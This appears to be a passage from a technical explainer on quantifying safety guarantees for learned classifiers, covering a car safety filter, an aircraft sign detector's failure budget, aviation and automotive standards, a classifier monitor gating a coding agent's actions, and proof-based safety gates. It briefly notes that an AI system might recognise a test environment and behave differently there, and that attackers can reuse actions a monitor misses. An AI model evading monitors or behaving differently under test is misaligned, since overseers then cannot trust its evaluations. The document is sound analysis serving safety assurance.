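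Other shifts are detectable in principle but too rare to notice. If 0.1% of inputs are a new kind of violation that the classifier always misses, the joint miss probability rises from 0.05% to about 0.15%. But a window of 100 inputs contains no such violations about 90% of the time.

Human checks of random texts can reveal both problems. People who label 1,000 random texts under the new policy should find about 10 missed violations, compared with an average of 0.5 under the old one. The rarer shift would take several thousand labels to detect reliably.

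### Adjusting the threshold after each error

When the truth becomes known soon after each decision, adaptive conformal inference can use a system's mistakes to adjust its threshold. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies this method to a filter that switches a simulated car from its normal controller to a more cautious one.

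A learned function predicts how safe the next action is, and the filter subtracts a margin based on past overestimates. If the result is too low, the cautious controller takes over. After each step, the filter compares its prediction with a value calculated from the new observation. An error occurs when the prediction was too optimistic by more than the margin. The filter then updates its working error level αₜ:

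αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target error rate, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. Errors lower αₜ, which generally makes the margin larger.

The guarantee needs no assumption about how the data shift. Once αₜ falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite and no further error is possible until αₜ recovers. It therefore never falls below −λ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

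average error rate ≤ α + (α₁ + λ)/(λT).

Huriot and colleagues used α = 20% and λ = 0.05 in their first experiment. If α₁ is also 20%, the limit is 25% over 100 steps and 20.5% over 1,000.

This limit permits 800 correct predictions followed by 200 errors in a row, and the update rule as written doesn't prevent that. After 800 steps without an error, αₜ has risen from 0.2 to 8.2, and 200 consecutive errors only bring it back to 0.2. For most of that time αₜ is above 1, where the margin is zero, so the filter is least cautious after a long run without errors. A limit on the average error rate may be enough when each error does a small, separate harm, but a car can crash within a few consecutive errors.

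The filter did improve on a fixed threshold in simulation. In the harder of two environments, the car with a fixed threshold spent an average of 140 of 1,000 steps in states that the learned function rated unsafe. An adaptive threshold with a 10% target reduced this to 20 steps, but the car reached fewer goals, 0.8 per run instead of 1.16.

Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft, partly because it concerns the learned function's ratings and not actual collisions. That function serves as the specification, so if it rates an obstacle as safe both before and after each step, the filter records no error even if the car hits it.

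## Giving a learned component a share of the failure budget

An aircraft or a car can fail for many reasons besides a classifier's mistakes, such as a broken camera or a cut cable. Regulators often limit how likely the whole system is to fail, and engineers divide that limit among the components. Each component's share is its failure budget. If the component is a trained classifier, the engineers also have to convert its budget into a miss rate they can test.

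### Dividing a limit with a fault tree

A fault tree starts with the failure engineers want to avoid and works back to its causes, which are combined at gates. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so the failure probability is at most the sum of the causes' probabilities. At an AND gate, all the causes have to occur together, so if they are independent, the failure probability is the product of their probabilities.

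Suppose a warning system may fail on at most one trip in 1,000, and it fails if its camera, detector or display fails. The engineers could allow a failure probability of 0.0003 for the camera, 0.0005 for the detector and 0.0002 for the display. If the best camera they can buy fails on one trip in 100, they can fit two. If the failures are independent, both cameras fail on the same trip with probability 0.01², or 0.0001.

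Installing a second copy of the detector wouldn't help in the same way, because two copies of one network make the same mistake when they receive the same picture.

In civil aviation, the maximum allowed probability of a failure depends on how serious its effects are. Pai cites US guidance for small aircraft that sets this limit at 0.001 per flight hour for minor failures, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload. For a catastrophic failure of an airliner, the usual limit is about one in a billion per flight hour.

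### Why software gets a level of rigour

Fault trees suit hardware because parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure, and two parts of the same type usually fail at different times. A programming error, however, is present in every copy of the program from the start, and it causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. Engineers call this a systematic failure, as opposed to a random one.

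According to Pai, aviation's software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely instead on a rigorous process for finding and correcting errors. The process depends on a development assurance level. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, slides from the Technical University of Munich, lists five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety.

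The same network can need different levels in different roles. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a network that recognises airport signs. If it only shows the signs to the pilot, it can have level D. If it triggers warnings or emergency braking, it needs level C. If it helps steer an aircraft without a pilot, it needs level A or B, depending on the aircraft type.

A development level does not specify how often the software will fail. The recommended practice for fault trees leaves out software errors, which amounts to giving them a probability of zero. This can be reasonable for an ordinary program, because engineers can check each function against an exact requirement and correct any errors they find. A trained detector will still make mistakes after the most careful development, so a fault tree that leaves them out will underestimate the probability of failure.

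### Whether a fixed network has a failure probability

The argument against giving a network a failure probability has three premises:

1. A network that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input.
2. Its failures are therefore systematic, like programming errors.
3. Engineers control systematic failures through rigorous development and don't give them probabilities.

Pai accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. The network is not random but its inputs are, so adding up the frequencies of the images that it gets wrong gives its failure probability:

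P(failure) = Σ P(x), summed over all inputs x that the network gets wrong.

A learned detector's error rate is often high enough to measure, which is a good reason to treat it differently from ordinary software. A few hundred labelled images can show that a detector misses about 10% of signs, while no practical test can show that a program fails only once in a billion hours. The fact that a detector gets some inputs wrong is a weaker reason, because ordinary software does too.

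The network's failure probability also differs from a hardware failure rate because it changes with the mix of images and does not show whether failures are independent. An engineer could therefore accept that the probability exists and still object to multiplying it at an AND gate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) acknowledges in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further work.

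### The budget for an aircraft's sign detector

Pai's main example is an emergency braking system analysed a year earlier in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). A camera on a taxiing aircraft takes images, and a neural network checks each one for the "No Entry" signs that mark restricted areas. When the system confirms a sign, it alerts the crew. It can also apply the brakes, but Pai analyses only the alert.

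The pilot should see the sign anyway, so the safety assessment rates a failed alert as minor. The budget then follows in three steps:

1. The limit for a minor failure is 0.001 per flight hour.
2. The fault tree allows 0.0004 per flight for failures to detect signs. An average flight lasts four hours, so this is 0.0001 per hour, or a tenth of the limit.
3. An average flight meets two signs, so the budget for each sign is 0.0002.

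Pai states the last figure per taxi operation, which fits an aircraft that meets one sign on its way to the runway and one on its way back. If each flight met eight signs, the detector's allowed probability of missing each one would fall to 0.00005.

### From the budget to a miss rate per image

The system does not rely on a single image. It looks at 12 images in a row and confirms a sign if the network detects one in at least six of them. It therefore overlooks a real sign when the network misses it in seven or more. If p is the miss rate per image and the misses are independent, the probability of this is

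P(sign overlooked) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ.

This equals the budget of 0.0002 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. At that miss rate, the formula gives 0.00005, a quarter of the budget.

The tolerable miss rate depends strongly on the confirmation rule:

| Detections needed to confirm a sign | Largest tolerable miss rate | Chance of overlooking a sign at a 10% miss rate |
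|---|---|---|
| 5 of 12 | about 17% | 0.0003% |
| 6 of 12 | 12.4% | 0.005% |
| 7 of 12 | about 8% | 0.054% |

A lower confirmation threshold allows a worse detector but lets through more false alerts. Pai's fault tree includes false alerts as a form of the same failure, but his calculation covers only overlooked signs. He says the requirements are too optimistic because they omit false detections, which he leaves to future work.

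False alerts could easily use up the budget, because most of a taxi takes place where there is no sign. Suppose the system checks 500 separate sets of 12 images during one taxi, none of which contains a sign, and the network raises a false alarm on 10% of images. Even if the errors are independent, the system will average 0.27 false alerts per taxi, over 1,000 times the budget. Bringing the average down to 0.0002 would require a false-alarm rate of about 2.8% per image.

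### How many test images

Pai wants the measured miss rate to be within 0.012 of the true one, which is half the gap between the required 0.1 and the tolerable 0.124. He allows a 0.1% chance of a larger error. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

n ≥ ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²), or 26,393 images.

Pai notes that this figure is pessimistic and that other methods could reduce it. To show only that the true miss rate is below 12.4%, far fewer images are enough with the exact binomial bound. With 10% misses among about 1,800 images, the upper 99.9% bound is 12.4%.

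Either figure counts independent images, so the safest course is to take one image from each approach.

### What the earlier analysis got wrong

Dmitriev and colleagues allowed a miss rate of up to 0.19 per image and required five detections out of 12. Pai reports that they calculated this with a Poisson distribution, while acknowledging that a binomial would be more precise. With their values, the binomial formula, which is exact for a fixed number of independent images, gives a 0.0004 chance of overlooking a sign, twice the budget of 0.0002. The budget was also 0.0004 before it was divided between two signs, although the match may be a coincidence.

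Pai also corrects their fault tree, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function, as if some equipment had stopped working. But a classifier normally fails by overlooking a sign while every part of the system is working. The difference matters because an equipment self-test can detect a dead camera but can't detect that the network failed to recognise a sign.

Pai also moves the confirmation rule from the braking controller, where Dmitriev and colleagues placed it, into the learned component. The budget of 0.0002 then applies to the component's final output for a sign, and the engineers can derive the requirement for single images from that budget.

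### Twelve images in about a second

The calculation depends on the 12 images failing independently, which is doubtful because frames taken close together tend to share errors. In the system's design, the aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second. Reacting and stopping therefore take about 66 metres. The system has to detect the sign from at most 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images.

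The following detectors all miss 10% of images:

| How the misses occur | Chance of overlooking a sign |
|---|---|
| Independently, at the same rate on every approach | 0.005% |
| Independently, but at 50% on the 1% of approaches that are in fog and 9.6% on the rest | 0.39% |
| In all 12 images or in none | 10% |
| *Budget* | *0.02%* |

In the fog example, the detector's failure rate is almost 20 times its budget, even though the images within an approach are still treated as independent. If all 12 images fail together, the rate is 500 times the budget. The detector uses up its whole budget if the images all share the same result on just 0.15% of approaches and are independent on the others.

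The tolerable miss rate depends heavily on the assumption that the images fail independently. Suppose the alert became more critical and the budget fell a thousandfold, to 0.0000002. Under the formula, the tolerable miss rate would fall only from 12.4% to about 4.4%. Such a modest improvement in the detector seems unlikely to make the aircraft a thousand times safer. If the images all failed together, the miss rate would have to fall to 0.0000002.

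### Setting requirements and verifying them

Pai agrees that the images are not independent. They come from one continuous video, and the network has no memory that could make its errors less alike. He replies that the formula only sets the requirements, and that engineers must not use it to verify that the detector meets them. They have to do that with realistic sequences of images.

This reply works for one of Pai's requirements, that the system overlook fewer than 0.0002 of signs. Engineers can test this directly by running the whole component on recorded approaches and counting the signs it fails to confirm. The recordings already include any dependence among the 12 images. By the zero-miss bound, about 15,000 independent approaches without an overlooked sign would give 95% confidence. Recording that many approaches would take a lot of taxiing, but it is possible, and each approach needs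 only one label.

The reply is much weaker for the requirement on single images, because the requirements meet the budget only if misses are independent. Pai says they meet it by construction and describe the worst tolerable case, since random behaviour lies between perfect behaviour and consistent failure. But misses that cluster on certain approaches are worse than independent ones. A detector could miss exactly 10% of images, as permitted, by missing every image of one sign in ten.

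The 10% requirement is still useful for rejecting detectors. Misses that come in streaks make the confirmation rule less effective, so a detector that misses well over 12% of images will almost certainly exceed the budget. Developers can identify such a detector early with a modest number of labelled images, but they need the test on whole approaches before they can accept one.

Pai also limits the share of misses within a set of 12 images to 18.7%, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. Even a detector with independent misses and a 10% miss rate would exceed this limit in about 11% of sets, so the limit can't apply to every set. If it applies only to the average across sets, it is redundant, because the 10% requirement is stricter.

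### What the standards require

None of the published standards sets a fixed maximum error rate for learned components. Some set numerical limits for hardware or for complete safety functions, and others require the developer to choose a limit and justify it. The main documents are IEC 61508 for industrial equipment; ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles; ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its planned successor TS 22440 for AI in safety functions generally; UL 4600 for autonomous products; and EASA's guidance and the joint standard ARP6983/ED-324 for aviation.

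| Document | Status | Where numerical limits come from | What it requires for a learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Second edition, 2010 | The standard, for whole safety functions | Rigorous development methods |
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | The standard, for random hardware failures | Rigorous development methods |
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022 | The developer | Evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
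| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | The developer | An assurance argument |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, 2024 | None | Nothing binding |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft in June 2026 | Not final | Not final |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | The developer | A safety case |
| EASA concept paper | Issue 02, 2024; Issue 03 proposed in 2026 | The aircraft's safety assessment | A conservative estimate of failure probability, where the assessment is quantitative |
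| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft in October 2026 | Not final | Not final |

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels. For a safety function that operates continuously, the lowest level allows one dangerous failure per 100,000 to 1 million hours, and the highest allows one per 100 million to 1 billion hours. For a function that acts only occasionally, the lowest level allows it to fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed.

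A 5% miss rate does not by itself qualify a detector for that lowest level, because the range covers the entire function, including the sensor and the brakes, and the standard separately requires measures against systematic faults. Its failure-rate calculations mainly cover random hardware failures, although an annex describes a statistical method for software with a long operating record.

ISO 26262 makes the same division. At its strictest level, dangerous random hardware failures must occur less than once per 100 million hours, while software must meet requirements for its design, review and testing. The standard covers malfunctions, and a detector that runs as built but misses a pedestrian has arguably not malfunctioned.

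ISO 21448 fills this gap by covering hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design or performance is not good enough. The developer has to state how much risk is acceptable, derive a test target from it, and show that the vehicle meets that target. A classifier's miss rate belongs in this analysis. Similarly, Pai labels his detector's failures "insufficient performance" to distinguish them from hardware faults. The standard sets no universal limit on the miss rate because the harm from a miss depends on the vehicle and the road.

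ISO/PAS 8800 applies the ideas of both vehicle standards to AI. It requires an assurance argument, a structured explanation of why the evidence supports the claim that the AI system is safe enough. A developer can include a numerical target for the miss rate, but has to explain how that target follows from the vehicle's safety requirements. For the sign detector, the explanation would have to include the assumption that misses on the 12 images are independent.

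ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes by whether existing safety standards can cover it, can cover it with additional measures, or cannot cover it. As a technical report, it contains guidance but no requirements. TS 22440 is meant to add requirements. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, listed TS 22440 in June 2026 as a draft with an appendix on judging AI tools that engineers use during development.

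UL 4600 also centres on an argument, called a safety case, and requires developers to choose indicators that show whether its claims remain true in operation. For the sign detector, one indicator could be the share of crew-reported signs that the system had failed to confirm. If that share rose above 0.0002, the developer would know that the original claim was wrong or no longer applied.

### Aviation guidance and rules

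EASA's 2024 concept paper comes closest to requiring Pai's calculation. When an aircraft's safety assessment is quantitative, the paper expects performance metrics to give a conservative estimate of how likely the learned component is to fail. It suggests an approach in which developers:

- define the component's failure modes and choose metrics that reflect them,
- add a margin for the difference between test performance and performance on new data,
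- convert the result into a failure probability,
- work out how later processing changes that probability, and
- look for operating conditions in which errors are concentrated.

The 6-of-12 rule would enter at the fourth step, and the fifth could reveal the fog that makes the rule fail. EASA also warns that bounds on performance with new data are averages over all inputs. It advises engineers who duplicate a component to make it more reliable to check that the two versions make uncorrelated errors. The paper does not explain how large the margins should be or how to derive a miss rate from a budget, and Pai wrote partly to fill that gap.

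EASA limits the consequences of errors in these numbers by restricting where applicants can use learned components. At first, it will accept them only at assurance level C or below. It also rules out the common practice of lowering an item's assurance level because other items back it up. Under these limits, the sign classifier could inform a pilot or trigger emergency braking, but it could not yet help steer an aircraft that has no pilot.

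The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is still writing the binding rules. EASA proposed its first rules on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 and Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, according to its paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). Issue 03 extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no human present, and EASA took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards such requirements.

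The industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publishing guidelines on developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. By October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027. Pai has contributed parts of his method to the committee, so the final version may include more on how to turn a failure budget into a miss rate.

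In a 2026 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues also test an argument-based approach, called Overarching Properties, on an AI system that helps an aircraft align with a runway. The developer has to argue that the specified behaviour is what people want, that the system behaves as specified, and that anything else it does is acceptably safe. Each argument rests on stated premises that a reviewer can challenge. For Pai's detector, a reviewer would probably first challenge the premise that its failures on 12 images taken within about a second are independent.

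## Whether the assembled argument is a safety guarantee

Suppose a coding agent proposes up to 20 actions in each run, and a classifier checks every one. If it flags an action, the run stops and a person takes over. The developer wants to state how often the agent will carry out an unsafe action. The developer can calculate this rate, but the result depends on six premises.

### Six premises

1. The labels capture the true property. Mostly assumed: developers can measure how often reviewers agree with each other, but reviewers can agree and all be wrong.
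2. The calibration data represent operation. Assumed, unless the developer samples at random from real use, which makes the premise true for the period sampled.
3. The miss rate and the base rate are below stated limits, at a stated confidence. Measured: a proved theorem turns the counts into limits, provided the cases are independent draws.
4. The model of the system is conservative, meaning that it includes every way the system can fail. Mostly assumed: here, harm must come only from an action that is unsafe by itself and that the classifier passed. Engineers may be able to prove parts of this, such as that the agent cannot act without the classifier's approval.
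5. The calculation allows for dependence between actions. Proved: the union bound holds however the misses are related.
6. Any later shift stays within a stated limit. Assumed.

An error in the first premise adds to the final figure. Suppose one action in 1,000 is unsafe in a way that both the reviewers and the classifier overlook. Over 20 actions, this adds at most 2 percentage points to the probability that at least one action is unsafe.

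### The claim for 20 actions

Suppose tests show that the miss rate is at most 5% and the base rate is at most 1%, each with 95% confidence. Each limit is wrong in at most 5% of tests, so both are correct with at least 90% confidence. Then

joint miss probability ≤ 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 per action,

and, by the union bound,

P(at least one missed violation in 20 actions) ≤ 20 × 0.0005 = 1%.

The smallest samples that could support these limits are 59 violations, all caught, and 299 random actions, none unsafe. If violations are rare, measuring the joint miss probability directly would take less effort, since about 4,600 random actions without a missed violation give the same limit of 0.0005 at 90% confidence. Multiplying two rates is worthwhile mainly when the developer has another source of violations, such as incident reports or staged attacks. But those may differ from the violations that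 occur in ordinary use, which weakens the second premise.

The result also depends on how much change the developer allows for after calibration:

| Assumed limit on the shift | Joint miss probability per action | Missed violation in 20 actions |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.0005 | 1% |
| Density ratio of at most 2 | 0.001 | 2% |
| Total variation distance of at most 0.01 | 0.0105 | 21% |

In the last row, the allowance for shift accounts for 20 of the 21 percentage points. Even a classifier known to miss nothing in the calibration conditions would only lower the figure to 20%, so more calibration data can't help much. The developer could instead repeat the direct test on recent actions. This would replace the assumption about shift with a measurement, which would hold until conditions changed again.

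### Stating the claim in words

An honest safety report might put it this way:

> We tested the classifier, at its current threshold, on actions that the agent proposed in ordinary use in September. We are at least 90% confident that the agent would carry out an action our reviewers consider unsafe in at most 1% of runs of up to 20 actions. This 1% limit applies only while the agent, its tasks, the classifier and our safety policy stay as they were in September. If no kind of action has become more than twice as common since then, the limit is 2%. If up to one action in 100 could now be of a new kind, the limit is 21%. We have not measured which of these limits applies today.

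This statement leaves out several things a user might care about:

- Attackers. Someone who finds an unsafe action that the classifier passes can repeat it, which could break either limit on the shift.
- Severity. A missed violation could be a deleted test file or a stolen customer database.
- Scale. A service with 10,000 runs a day could have 100 bad runs a day and still meet the 1% limit. For a run of 1,000 actions, the limit would be 50% even without a shift.
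- Uneven risk. The agent could fail every time on a type of task that makes up 1% of runs.
- Combined effects. Several actions that are acceptable separately could be harmful together.
- Behaviour under test. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that experiments can hardly rule out a system that recognises the test environment and behaves differently there.
- Usefulness. A classifier that stopped every run at its first action would meet the limit easily.

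### The argument that proof differs in kind

One side of the debate holds that no classifier can provide the assurance that a proof can. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers an AI system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters, with a gate that accepts or rejects each change. At step n, the gate accepts a share δₙ of unsafe changes (its miss rate) and a share tₙ of safe ones. Scrivens wants the δₙ to have a finite sum, so that there is some chance of never accepting an unsafe change, and the tₙ to have an infinite sum, so that the system never stops improving.

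The theorem states that a classifier cannot meet both conditions under these assumptions:

- Safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features the classifier sees. Any set of feature values that never occurs among unsafe changes also never occurs among safe ones, and a measure of the difference between the two distributions, the Rényi divergence, is finite at a high enough order.
- Neither distribution changes over time.
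- The miss rate falls at least as fast as c/nᵖ, for some constant c and some p above 1.

The proof uses Hölder's inequality to show that

tₙ ≤ C·δₙᵝ,

where C is a constant and β is less than 1 but large enough that pβ is above 1. The tₙ then shrink at least as fast as 1/nᵖᵝ, so their sum is finite. In other words, a gate that becomes strict enough about unsafe changes must eventually reject almost all safe ones too.

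Limiting the total miss rate can make a classifier reject almost all safe changes. Suppose the classifier's scores for safe and unsafe changes follow normal distributions with means one standard deviation apart, and its miss rates over a million steps may add up to at most 1. The best possible classifier would then accept only about 87 of a million safe changes.

Scrivens contrasts this with a simple proof-based gate for a robot controller. Suppose the original controller keeps the robot at least D away from every obstacle in a fixed list of scenarios, and changing its parameters by x moves the robot's path by at most L·x. Every change smaller than D/L is then safe in those scenarios. A gate that accepts only such changes never accepts an unsafe one, and it can keep accepting safe ones indefinitely.

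This is a real advantage, but the theorem does not show that it comes from using a proof. The proof-based gate is also a yes-or-no rule, and if the overlap assumption held for all its inputs, it could not accept safe changes without also accepting unsafe ones. It avoids this limit because its input is the full parameters, and any particular setting of those is either safe or unsafe. A classifier that measured the distance from the original controller could apply the same rule. Unlike an ordinary classifier, the gate is given D and L, which somebody has to establish.

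The condition on the sum of the miss rates also leaves out the base rate of unsafe proposals. The risk at each step is the probability that a proposal is unsafe and the classifier misses it, so a classifier with a constant miss rate could keep the total risk finite if unsafe proposals became rare quickly enough. The theorem also does not rule out the claim about 20 actions, because it is about infinite sequences. Scrivens accepts that a classifier may be good enough for about 100 steps with a generous risk budget.

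Scrivens's companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), reports that 18 classifiers all failed the two conditions on a controller with 240 parameters. Some were very weak, including one that accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones. In a separate test on artificial data, the best classifier accepted 18.5% of unsafe changes and 86.4% of safe ones. It still failed, because any constant miss rate above zero adds up to infinity over endless steps.

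For language models, the proof-based gate has its own problem with how safety is defined. When Scrivens applied it to GPT-2, a changed model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value, so a model that wrote fluent harmful text could pass. In the companion paper's experiment on a larger model, a stricter test with 50 prompts found 20 violations that a simpler check had missed. Scrivens says the experiment validates the mechanism but not the adequacy of the safety test.

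In both experiments, Scrivens also had to estimate L, with a fivefold safety margin, instead of proving a value for it. All 50 sampled changes to GPT-2 within the permitted distance were safe by the perplexity test. Without a proved value of L, those samples show only that fewer than 5.8% of such changes are unsafe, at 95% confidence. Scrivens replies that better engineering can improve an estimate of L but cannot remove a classifier's errors when the distributions overlap. The paper does prove a value of L for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters.

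### What a proof takes for granted

The other side points out that every proof is relative to a specification and a model. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, agree with Scrivens that tests cannot replace proof, because safety is a statement about every input and a list of passed tests covers only some of them. But they list four conditions that a safety proof depends on and does not establish:

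1. The program that checks the proof accepts only valid proofs.
2. The mathematical theory behind the proof is consistent.
3. The formal definition of safety means what people intended.
4. The deployed system can do nothing that the model of it cannot.

The first condition can fail in practice. Kang and Kim report that the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed several bugs in 2026 that could have let it accept invalid proofs. Still, many people use the same checker and theory, so evidence about them accumulates across thousands of proofs. Each deployed system, however, needs its own evidence that the model matches it.

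The last two conditions correspond to premises in the classifier argument. A formal definition may not mean what people intended, just as labels may not capture the true property, and a model that omits some of the system's behaviour is not conservative. A proof against an exact definition needs no calibration data, miss rate or base rate. Within its scope, it also covers inputs that an attacker chooses, which no random sample can do. But when the definition is itself a trained classifier, as with the stop-sign network, the developer still needs the miss rate.

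*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says formal verification gives a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". It adds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems.

Errors in the model can also add up over a run. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a system proved safe relative to a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Over n steps, the system is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1% and 20 steps, that is 81.8%, so the chance of failure could be as high as 18.2%. A total variation distance of 0.01 per action adds a similar amount, 20 percentage points, to the classifier's claim.

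### Trying to define harmful prompts formally

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that guardrail classifiers, which screen text for harmful content, flag everything in a formally defined harmful region. Such a classifier turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, multiplies each number by a weight, and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. Kezins and colleagues collected these lists for thousands of toxic prompts and drew a box around them, bounded by the lowest and highest values in each direction.

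The lowest possible total in the box comes from using the lower limit for each input with a positive weight and the upper limit for each input with a negative weight. If this total is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

The proof failed for every box on all three classifiers tested. Some of the toxic prompts used to draw the boxes scored far below the threshold, so ordinary testing would have found misses too.

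They also checked how many new toxic prompts each kind of region would capture, using 100 that they had held back. For the largest classifier, based on Llama-3.1-8B, the answer depended heavily on the region's shape:

| Shape of the harmful region | Held-back toxic prompts inside |
|---|---|
| One box | 23% |
| Several boxes | At most 28% |
| Mixture of bell-shaped distributions | Up to 97% |

Even if the proof for the single box had succeeded, it would have left about 77% of toxic prompts uncovered. Kezins and colleagues attribute this to how widely the larger model spreads its representations of harm. The number of dimensions probably explains much of it too. Llama's lists contain 4,096 numbers, so the box has limits in 4,096 directions, and a new prompt has to be within all of them. With 9,900 prompts defining the box, a new one falls outside the limits in any given direction with probability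 2/9,901. If the directions were independent, only about 44% of new prompts would be inside the box.

The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks because Kezins and colleagues set the boundary of that region at the 5th percentile of density, so it should capture most similar prompts. A region containing every possible prompt would capture 100%. The proof is also weaker with this shape, because it shows only that 80% of the fitted distribution scores above the threshold, and real prompts need not follow that distribution.

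An ordinary statistical estimate is more informative than the formal result. The Llama classifier flagged all 100 held-back toxic prompts, with the threshold set at the lowest score among them. If they were a random sample, the zero-miss bound puts the miss rate for similar prompts below 3%, at 95% confidence. This estimate doesn't cover prompts written to evade the classifier, but neither does the formal result, which applies only to the classifier's last layer and produced no certified box.

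### What counts as a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires a system with guaranteed safety to have a quantitative guarantee relative to a world model. The specification must also express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation, and the world model must cover every future effect relevant to safety, overestimating the possibilities where feasible.

The paper also ranks specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A logical formula that uses neural networks to recognise some concepts is at level 4, so the paper allows learned specifications. Verifiers are ranked from 0 to 10, and strong guarantees need level 8 or above. At level 9, the true failure probability must never exceed the stated bound. The claim about 20 actions does not meet the level 9 standard, because its bound may be wrong in up to 10% of tests. It also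 lacks a world model, since the reviewers judge the agent's actions and nobody models the consequences of those actions.

When nobody can define harm formally, the paper also accepts an estimated bound that converges as the verifier uses more computation. That would not fix the first premise, because more computation by the verifier does not correct a classifier trained on wrong labels.

Other researchers use the word "guarantee" more loosely. Bensalem and colleagues use it for a bound on a probability, which would include the claim about 20 actions. They prefer yes-or-no certification where possible, but argue that it is ill-defined for a whole system because language models are random. That argument goes too far, since a program that chooses at random between two safe actions is certainly safe. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) cautions that probabilistic guarantees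 may miss rare events and are hard to use when reasoning about larger systems. It seems fair to call the 20-action claim a conditional, probabilistic guarantee if its conditions appear next to the number, but calling it simply a safety guarantee would mislead most readers.

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a property they can define exactly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that engineers can define safety for a whole vehicle even when they cannot define correct object detection. Similarly, developers of a coding agent can replace the inexact rule "take no harmful action" with "send data only to these three servers". A proof that the network settings enforce this second rule would cover any number of actions, including those planned by an attacker, provided the model of the network includes every route by which data can leave. The classifier would then be needed only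 for harms that nobody can define exactly.
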